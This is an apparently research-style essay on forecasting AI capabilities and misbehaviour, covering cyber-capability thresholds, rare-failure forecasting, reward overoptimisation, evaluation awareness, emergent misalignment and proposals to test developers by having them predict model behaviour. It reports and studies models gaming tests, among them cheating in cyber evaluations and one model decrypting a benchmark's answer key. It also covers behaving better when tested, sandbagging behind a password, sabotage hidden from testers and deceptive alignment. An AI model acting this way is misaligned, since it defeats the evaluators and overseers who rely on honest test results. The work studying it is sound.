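OpenAI's own classifications show that the interval between two thresholds can be short. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber. Roughly, a High model removes existing obstacles to attacks at scale, and a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* quotes OpenAI's description of what Astra can do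 with suitable tools and access, which closely matches the definition of Critical.

About seven months passed between the two classifications, and less than four weeks between the public warning and the decision. AISI's two doubling times imply growth by factors of 1.8 and 2.8 over seven months. High and Critical may therefore have differed by only a factor of two or three on a scale like AISI's, or somewhat more if progress was faster than both trends.

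But nobody could have worked this out in February, because OpenAI defines the levels in words and not as time horizons, so even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not have given a date for Critical. The date also depended on when OpenAI ran its tests and how cautiously it interpreted the results. Since the High classification was precautionary, GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of that level, in which case the real interval was shorter than seven months.

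A trend can still help a developer decide when to start preparing, provided someone first links the measured quantity to the threshold. If safeguards take six months to build and the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.9 to 8 months, the cautious choice is to start when models are a factor of four below the threshold. That will be much too early if progress is slow. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too soon can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

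Defenders also need to know when the same ability will reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. With the same lag after Astra's release in September, open-weight models would reach this ability between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The calculation from the lag needs no doubling time, but it assumes the lag is stable, and AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

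### From a simulated network to a defended one

A model that finishes The Last Ones can attack a small, weakly protected network once it has access. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might lead someone to cut off the attack.

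Zero Energy is closer to a real network but still differs from one in many of the same ways. It has automated protection but no security team to watch for or respond to attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences, including that the network is small and has no real users or cloud services. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

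Defenders could stop most attacks even with a small chance of catching each step. If an attack takes 32 steps and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each one, a model that never makes a technical mistake would complete only 19% of its attacks. The range results can't be used to estimate the real chance of being stopped, which would differ between organisations. A 19% success rate would still not be reassuring, because an attacker can try many targets and a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168.

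Other features of the tests could make the models look weaker than they are. Bigger token budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the attack might improve the results, and AISI describes its findings on Zero Energy as a minimum. Haigh cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

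The tests also don't show whether a model would attack anything unasked, because AISI gave the models their goal. Even a success can be misleading about a model's skill, because the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to fix the configuration error and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Using both positions would let AISI measure a model's ability to get into a network separately from what it can do once inside.

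## Forecasting misbehaviour: rare failures, evaluation awareness and surprising generalisation

AISI's cyber tests measured what models can do. Researchers have also tried to extrapolate propensities, or how often models do something when left to choose. These forecasts have been most reliable when researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the number of users or how hard a developer optimises it. Forecasts of how a larger or differently trained model will behave have been much less reliable, and emergent misalignment, one of the best-known kinds of misbehaviour, surprised experts.

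### From a small test to heavy use

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test, but it will happen thousands of times after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures before anyone has seen one.

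The method relies on variation in a model's answers. A model that normally refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas might comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same prompt. Jones and colleagues call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. Researchers can learn almost nothing about it from one refusal, but they can estimate it by sending the prompt many times. They can also calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest rates, so the forecaster has to predict the highest rate among far more prompts than the test contained.

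Engineers face a similar problem when they use a few decades of river records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Extreme-value statistics helps because, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random numbers tends to follow one of three known distributions, whatever distribution the numbers came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the quantity −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution. This implies

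−log p(n) = A × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, and A and k are positive constants. OpenAI used the same type of curve to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, with compute in place of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit theirs to the ten highest values in the test.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Small probabilities also add up across users. If people send 500,000 prompts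 that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

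But the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If nearly three quarters of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. These errors are less alarming in absolute terms, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of a factor of 250. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5.

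Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour closer to what people mean by misalignment. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

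The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones requires six. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, although attackers adapt their prompts. Each curve describes one finished model, so it can't be used to forecast the next one.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chat model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, the chat model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, for example by writing needlessly long ones. This is a case of Goodhart's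 law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it closely resembles the Lucas critique.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as this optimisation goes on. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised a chat model against a small reward model and measured the true quality of its answers with the large one.

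They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the chat model itself changes. In both cases they measured a distance d between the original distribution of answers and the optimised one (the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence). True quality, counted from zero at the start, followed

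best-of-n: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Quality rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d depends only on the number of answers. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of answers, n | Distance, d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
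| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which here means about 150 answers. In the experiments, the small reward model's score kept rising after true quality began to fall, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, which they call "a true advance prediction". Few forecasts of misbehaviour meet that standard. However, the extrapolation was smaller than the values of n suggest, because the formula's input, d, grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with reward model size, so the researchers could predict peak quality for different sizes. A larger chat model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes.

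They could also partly explain the curve. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise. Picking the answers with the highest scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score. With the well-behaved kinds of noise they analysed, quality would still never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data but worse beyond a certain length. If they are right, β should shrink as reward models become more robust, and it did shrink as the models got larger.

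*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a chat model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, and it still treats accurate scaling laws as a goal.

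The experiments treated the large reward model as right by definition, so they left out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may stop holding once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. The curve is therefore least reliable for models capable of this manipulation, which are the ones that most worry safety researchers.

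### Whether evaluation awareness grows with model size

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so it would be useful to predict how well future models will detect tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this ability follows a power law in model size.

The researchers measured evaluation awareness using the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces when a model reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for prompts that suggested a test and subtracted the average for prompts that suggested ordinary use. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, called a probe. They then took 400 new prompts and measured how often a test prompt lay further along this direction than an ordinary prompt. An uninformative probe would get this right 50% of the time. A model's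 score was the distance from 50% at its best layer.

Across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, larger models tended to score higher. The researchers claim that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models, which goes well beyond the evidence. A model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone, and the researchers fitted the curve to existing models without testing it on a new, larger one. They also left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its scores, which did not rise with size, looked anomalous. This may be because those models had seen benchmark questions in training.

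In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked at more sizes within each family and included Qwen. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the probe's success rose from 71% at 0.5 billion parameters to 79% at 3 billion, fell to 69% at 7 billion, and was 73% at 32 billion. Among the Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily, from 76% at 2 billion to 59% at 27 billion. Manek also asked the models whether each prompt came from a test. The smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, about the same as guessing. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised benchmark questions.

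The two studies may disagree because they built their probes from different prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs and used identical tasks with each. For the same four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. In one comparison, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

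Another problem is that the test prompts among the 400 are multiple-choice questions while the ordinary ones are real user requests, so a program that only counts words can separate them almost perfectly. When Noël scrambled the labels that defined Manek's probes, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Devbunova (2026) gives a similar warning in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, based on experiments with a single 8-billion-parameter model.

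None of this shows that models can't recognise tests, and Noël does not claim that it does. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 under the one correction Noël could apply to their data. The trend may therefore be real, but nobody has yet shown that it would hold if the wording changed.

Testers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, models mentioned it in 13% to 16% of episodes with hazardous tasks, depending on the labelling method. But Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra almost never did. If stated awareness simply rose with capability, these advanced models should have mentioned it more often than most. They may, however, notice tests without mentioning them.

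Stated awareness can also rise while a model's size stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that study, models more often mentioned being tested as reinforcement learning went on. Mentions increased greatly during training aimed only at capabilities, before any training against deceptive behaviour. A curve with model size on its horizontal axis would show this as a vertical jump.

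### Whether errors become more consistent with scale

Some researchers fear that a highly capable AI will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. It could instead fail in scattered ways that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

They had a model answer the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

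error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 100% if its mistakes have no pattern. The table shows a version of this measure, based on squared differences, for three invented models answering a question with four options.

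| | Always gives the same wrong answer | Right 40% of the time, each wrong answer 20% | Right 70% of the time, each wrong answer 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Error | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The third model's answers vary less than the second's, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means that a larger share of a model's remaining error is erratic, not that the model has become more erratic overall.

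The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the pattern doesn't arise only because harder questions need more reasoning.

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became less coherent or stayed about the same, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the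 networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AIs fail at hard tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results on reasoning length support this better than their results on model size, which include trends in both directions. Their measure also works only on tasks with a known right answer. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the researchers themselves expect bias to dominate as the model improves, because it will get better at pursuing that objective. People who worry about misaligned goals mostly have this case in mind, but the tasks did not include it. The researchers also did not investigate why long reasoning makes errors less coherent, so they have no mechanism for predicting how far the pattern extends.

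### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had forecast from a trend. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then wrote insecure code, as they expected. But it also gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

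Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The natural assumption was that training on a narrow task would mainly change how the model did that task. Extrapolating a trend could not have corrected this assumption, because nobody had been measuring how often models fine-tuned on bad code talk about enslaving people. Capability forecasters had a similar problem with tasks that no small model could solve, but they knew which tasks to measure.

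The experiment also shows that a small change in the training data can change a propensity. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment did not appear. The model was the same size and learned to write the same kind of code, but the apparent reason for writing it was different.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question badly and another normally. A model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers might be able to tell in advance which behaviours fine-tuning will damage. But such forecasts would use information from inside the model, and they became possible only after researchers discovered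 the effect by accident.

### Why propensities may resist extrapolation

Capability tests usually have an answer key or a program that checks the result. For a propensity, someone has to decide what counts as an instance, and small differences in that decision can change the rate greatly. Heidari and colleagues used an AI judge to find signs of evaluation awareness in the answers of Olmo 3, a family of open models. When the judge had to choose a score from 0 to 3, and the lower one if in doubt, it scored between 3% and 6% of the fine-tuned models' answers above zero. When it could choose any number from 0 to 100, that share was between 57% and 67%. The two kinds of measurement, probes and stated awareness, were also only weakly correlated across individual prompts, with a correlation below 0.19 in all six models.

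*SayDo* gives evidence that labels can be consistent. Its researchers labelled every episode three times, changing first the instructions and then the AI that applied them, and the three sets of labels agreed on 97% to 98% of episodes. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by forecasting the probability of an exact sentence or keyword. This measurement is precise, but it can miss dangerous instructions that a model gives in other words.

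Propensities also seem to depend more on how developers train a model than on its size. In Heidari and colleagues' tests on the 0-to-3 scale, the largest Olmo 3 model showed some sign of awareness in 0.9% of answers before fine-tuning and 6.1% after the last stage. Size had a smaller and less regular effect. The rate was 3.2% for the fully trained Olmo with 7 billion parameters, about 5% for two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion, and 0.2% for a 49-billion-parameter model from another family. Heidari and colleagues also cite a study of 37 open models by Nayan and co-workers, who concluded that the ability to detect tests comes from training to follow instructions, not from scale. Another study they cite found that stated awareness rose in one stage of Olmo 3's training, fell in the next and rose again in the one after.

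*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Models did this slightly more often with more reasoning effort, but the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

Gao and colleagues' results are the best evidence that propensities can be forecast, since the constants in their formulas changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. However, they kept the rest of the training method fixed. Loss forecasts also depend on a fixed method, so a developer who never changed the training recipe might be able to forecast propensities too. In practice, developers change the recipe whenever they measure a propensity they dislike, whereas a falling loss rarely gives them a reason to change it.

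Some failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to catch reliably. If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Heidari and colleagues mention a real case from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. On two of the questions, after an ordinary search had failed, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one and decrypted the answer key. A random sample of 100 questions would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of those two.

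Jones and colleagues' forecasts show that rare failures can be predicted. Their method works only if the test prompts have at least a small chance of producing the failure, and if that chance rises smoothly towards the prompts most likely to produce it. If a model misbehaved only after a signal that testers never sent, every test prompt could have practically no chance of producing the failure, and the curve fitted to those prompts would not predict it.

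The same difficulty arises if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8.2%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. A forecaster would see misbehaviour fall by about two thirds, even though the rate in real use stayed at 10%.

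Several experiments suggest that this can happen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its stated awareness of tests, which made the model more likely to take misaligned actions in some cases. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, so part of the improvement they measured after training against scheming may have come from models recognising the tests. Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

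The main evidence against a large effect comes from Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who studied open-weight reasoning models. According to Heidari and colleagues, Knecht's team inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning and found little change in behaviour. The size of the effect probably varies between models and tests, so a forecaster would have to measure it each time. Counting how often models mention being tested would not be enough, because models that Deckenbach and co-workers fine-tuned on documents describing how researchers design evaluations scored better on safety tests without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

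## Proposals to test understanding of a model by predicting its behaviour

A model that recognises tests can do well on them without being safe, so some researchers want to test the developer as well as the model. They would ask the developer to predict what the model will do, and take success as a sign that the developer understands it. This works only if someone who doesn't understand the model would get the predictions wrong.

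### Predicting the next token on unseen prompts

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a very demanding test of this kind in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). A government would give the developer a few hundred varied, previously unseen prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developer would have to predict the probabilities it gives to the most likely next tokens, perhaps 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". Turner would allow some error but limit the average, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that predicting 2% when the true figure is 4% is as bad as predicting 20% when it is 40%.

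The developer could not use another AI to make the predictions unless the developer could predict that AI's outputs to the same standard. Without this rule, the developer could train a close imitation of the model and copy the imitation's answers.

Turner thought that developers would probably have to understand a model to predict its behaviour in this much detail. He also liked that the test would give companies a commercial reason to study how their models work and to build models that are easier to predict. A company that claimed to have changed an approved model only slightly could support the claim by predicting the new version's behaviour. The test would not depend on any particular theory of how AI might become dangerous.

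One drawback is that perhaps nobody could pass the test. Turner doubted that researchers could do so without serious effort even for a tiny model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. He considered starting with a generous error limit and tightening it over time, but he thought that asking only which algorithm a model would write for a programming task would be far too easy. The test also measures only predictability, so a model that reliably did harm could pass, and other rules would have to stop its release.

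Turner first presented the test as a sufficient condition for deploying a powerful model. He withdrew that claim on 26 June 2023, after an exchange with Evan Hubinger, and wrote that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and treat prediction as one test among many. On 26 March 2024 he added that he no longer endorsed the post, because he had realised that he did not believe in deceptive alignment, the hypothesised case of a model that behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves other goals. This reason concerned the danger the test was meant to guard against, and he did not say that prediction was a poor measure of understanding.

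### Predicting one set of test results from another

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), by Alan Chan and published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a less demanding proposal. Chan starts from the problem that users will put a model in far more situations than testers can, so it matters how well test results carry over to new situations. A developer who can't predict the results of a second batch of tests from the first probably can't predict how the model will behave in real use either.

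In his example, a developer applies for a licence and submits its test results. The regulator then writes new tests of the same general kind. If the developer's tests covered help with some chemical weapons, the new ones might cover others. The developer reads a detailed description of each new test in a monitored room, where it cannot run the model, and predicts whether the model will succeed. If little more than 50% of its predictions are correct, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release or refuse the licence.

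Chan worries about how to mark developers' predictions. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, but a regulator that penalised underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate. He suggests marking the written reasoning as well as the prediction. He also questions whether the exercise is worthwhile. A developer who is unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests instead, and predictions might be so uniformly poor that marking individual developers would achieve little.

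Unlike Turner, Chan lists scaling laws among the methods that developers might use. A developer could therefore do well on questions about capabilities by extrapolating scaling curves, and may not even need the model's past results. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies how to forecast a score from only a written description of the task and the experimental setup, so that researchers can judge whether a benchmark will be too easy or too hard before they build it. A forecaster who became good at this would have an advantage in Chan's test without having studied the model.

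### Shortcuts to a correct prediction

Hubinger had objected to tests based on prediction a few months before Turner's post, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He shared the goal of making developers show what sort of model they had and why they had got it, but he argued that behaviour is better evidence of capability than of alignment. If testers suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can fine-tune it on the relevant task, which will push it to perform. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already scores well by acting aligned, so further training on good behaviour won't expose it.

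Hubinger considered prediction as a way to measure understanding and found it inadequate. His first reason was that skill at predicting some cases may not carry over to the case that matters, in which a capable model has a real chance to act against its developers. Testers may be unable to create that case. The usual example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A model could in principle behave well until it saw the two factors, and testers couldn't show it the factors because they don't know them. In a follow-up comment, he added that a good test should offer some guarantee about the worst case. Average accuracy over a narrow set of prompts would leave evaluators with much the same problem as ordinary behavioural testing.

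He also objected that people can predict a model without understanding it. Language models learn by predicting text from the web, so someone who practises predicting web text will get better at predicting language models.

An experiment with much simpler systems shows how well this kind of shortcut can work. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers, such as a program that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They chose cases so that the classifier was right on half, which means that a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. Knowing only the task and the names of the possible answers, the predictors matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, a predictor has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes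 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), presumably because the same texts misled both.

Explanations of how the classifier worked made little difference. For the label "dentist", one method gave words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor". The predictors averaged 71.2% on that group of professions with either method. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the predictors could not rely on solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. A regulator could similarly favour prompts on which the model's answer differs from what a sensible person would expect.

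Hubinger's second shortcut is to train a similar model and see what it does. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss in the same way, using results from smaller models and needing a curve only to account for the difference in size. With or without a curve, the forecaster doesn't need to know how any of the models works.

Predicting a model's answers from those of another model works only if the two are sufficiently similar. In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations* (2024), a project that Hubinger mentored, Ho compared nine models' answers to questions about personality, such as whether the model would say that kindness to others is important. The best match was between two sizes of the same model, with a correlation of 0.76, while one of OpenAI's models resembled none of the others. Looking up how the same model had answered similarly worded questions generally worked better.

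Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. For most models, answers to the ordinary questions no longer predicted answers to the prefixed ones well, and some correlations turned negative. The lookup worked again when Ho used answers that the model had given with the same prefix. Different models' answers also mostly became more alike, so asking a similar model still had some value. But both methods require the forecaster to know the prefix, and Hubinger is concerned about conditions that testers can't reproduce.

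### What token-by-token predictions would add

Turner replied that skill with web text would reduce a forecaster's error only to some level. He expected that the forecaster would have to model the relevant circuits (the connected parts of the network that carry out a particular step), at least implicitly, to reduce it further. His rule against helper AIs already excluded training a similar model. He conceded that the rule needed tightening, because a system assembled from several predictable AIs may not be predictable itself.

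Successful curve fits show that predicting a coarse average does not require understanding, but they don't refute this reply, because they can't produce the predictions that Turner wanted. For example, nobody can tell from the forecast loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla which token the model will favour. Suppose that one model gives the true next token a probability of 50% on a first prompt and 4.1% on a second, and another model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.94 on the two prompts. A forecaster who confused the two models would get the loss right but be wrong by a factor of 12 about the true token's probability on each prompt. The forecaster also couldn't tell from the loss how each model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens, one of which might begin a harmful answer.

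The curve fits are also no evidence against the claim that understanding requires the ability to predict, but that claim needs to specify what a person should be able to predict. Someone who knows that a Go program plays to win, and is very good at the game, can predict that it will beat a novice but not where it will place its next stone. Similarly, a developer might know enough about a model's goals to be sure that it won't sabotage its users' work, without being able to say whether "unlocked" has a probability of 4% or 1%. This developer would fail Turner's test, so failing it is weak evidence of ignorance, though passing it could still be good evidence of understanding.

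Hubinger doubted that even passing such a test is good evidence of understanding. In reply to Turner's post, he described a superintelligent AI with some unrelated goal that predicts web text only because this is useful for now. The AI predicts web text so much better than any person that a forecaster can ignore how it works and treat it as a perfect predictor, making forecasts as good as their own knowledge of web text. When the AI gets a good opportunity to turn on its developers, it will stop predicting web text, and the forecasts will fail without warning.

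Turner answered that real models predict web text only approximately, so their exact probabilities probably reveal something about their internal workings, though he was very unsure how much. He agreed that many different algorithms could produce the same probabilities within the permitted error, and that 200 prompts might not be enough to tell them apart. If the test covered the ten most likely tokens on each of 200 prompts, the developer would supply 2,000 numbers. Chinchilla has 35 million times as many parameters. This suggests that a great many different models could share the same 2,000 numbers, although understanding a model doesn't require knowing every parameter.

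Hubinger also objected that a regulator can't declare a model safe on the basis of a guess, though Turner might be right that realistic models would not behave like the AI in the thought experiment. Turner accepted this, so he dropped the word "sufficient". He had been thinking of developers who predict the behaviour of gradually larger models, and do so often during training, so that they would not start with a superintelligence.

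A dishonest developer could defeat the test more simply. One commenter suggested training a model to be very stupid, and therefore predictable, unless its prompt begins with a secret password. The developer could then use the clever version while the government tested the stupid one. Volkswagen similarly sold cars that reduced their emissions when they detected an official test. Turner took the commenter's suggestion seriously. Another commenter pointed out that a developer who had almost passed could train the model to be more predictable on prompts like those in the test, without making it more predictable on others.

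### Predicting what happens when someone edits the model

In the same discussion, Turner suggested asking the developer to predict how editing a model would change its output. Researchers can switch off an attention head (a unit that carries information from one token to another) or replace the model's activations on one prompt with those from another. Knowledge of web text would not be enough to make the prediction, because the web contains no record of what the edited model writes.

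There is a philosophical reason to think that this would be a better test. Hempel's account required an explanation to show that an event was to be expected. Woodward (1997) argues that it should also show how the outcome would have differed if the conditions had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

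E = λ / (2π × r × ε₀)

where E is the strength of the field, λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges, explains this formula. A physicist can derive the formula from the law, and can also use the law to work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The formula on its own gives no answer for a loop.

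A scaling law does explain something by Woodward's standard, because the developer sets the amount of compute and the law correctly gives the loss that would have followed from a different amount. A trend over time does not meet this standard, since keeping a finished model in storage for a year would not lengthen its time horizon. The scaling law, however, holds only for a limited range of changes, like Hooke's law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far. The scaling law similarly stops applying if the developer changes the training method, and it never covered changes to the parts of a finished model. It explains how loss depends on compute, but not how a model produces its text.

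Predictions about edits could distinguish models that behave identically in every test. Suppose one model never sabotages a user's work. A second has a component that detects tests, and the model sabotages work only when that component is inactive. Testers see no sabotage from either model. If they switch off the component, the second model starts to sabotage work. A developer who had only extrapolated from past results would not have expected this. Anthropic saw a similar effect in some cases when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests. Editing can also help with the RSA-2048 problem. Testers can't supply the factors, but if they can find the component that responds to them, they can activate it directly.

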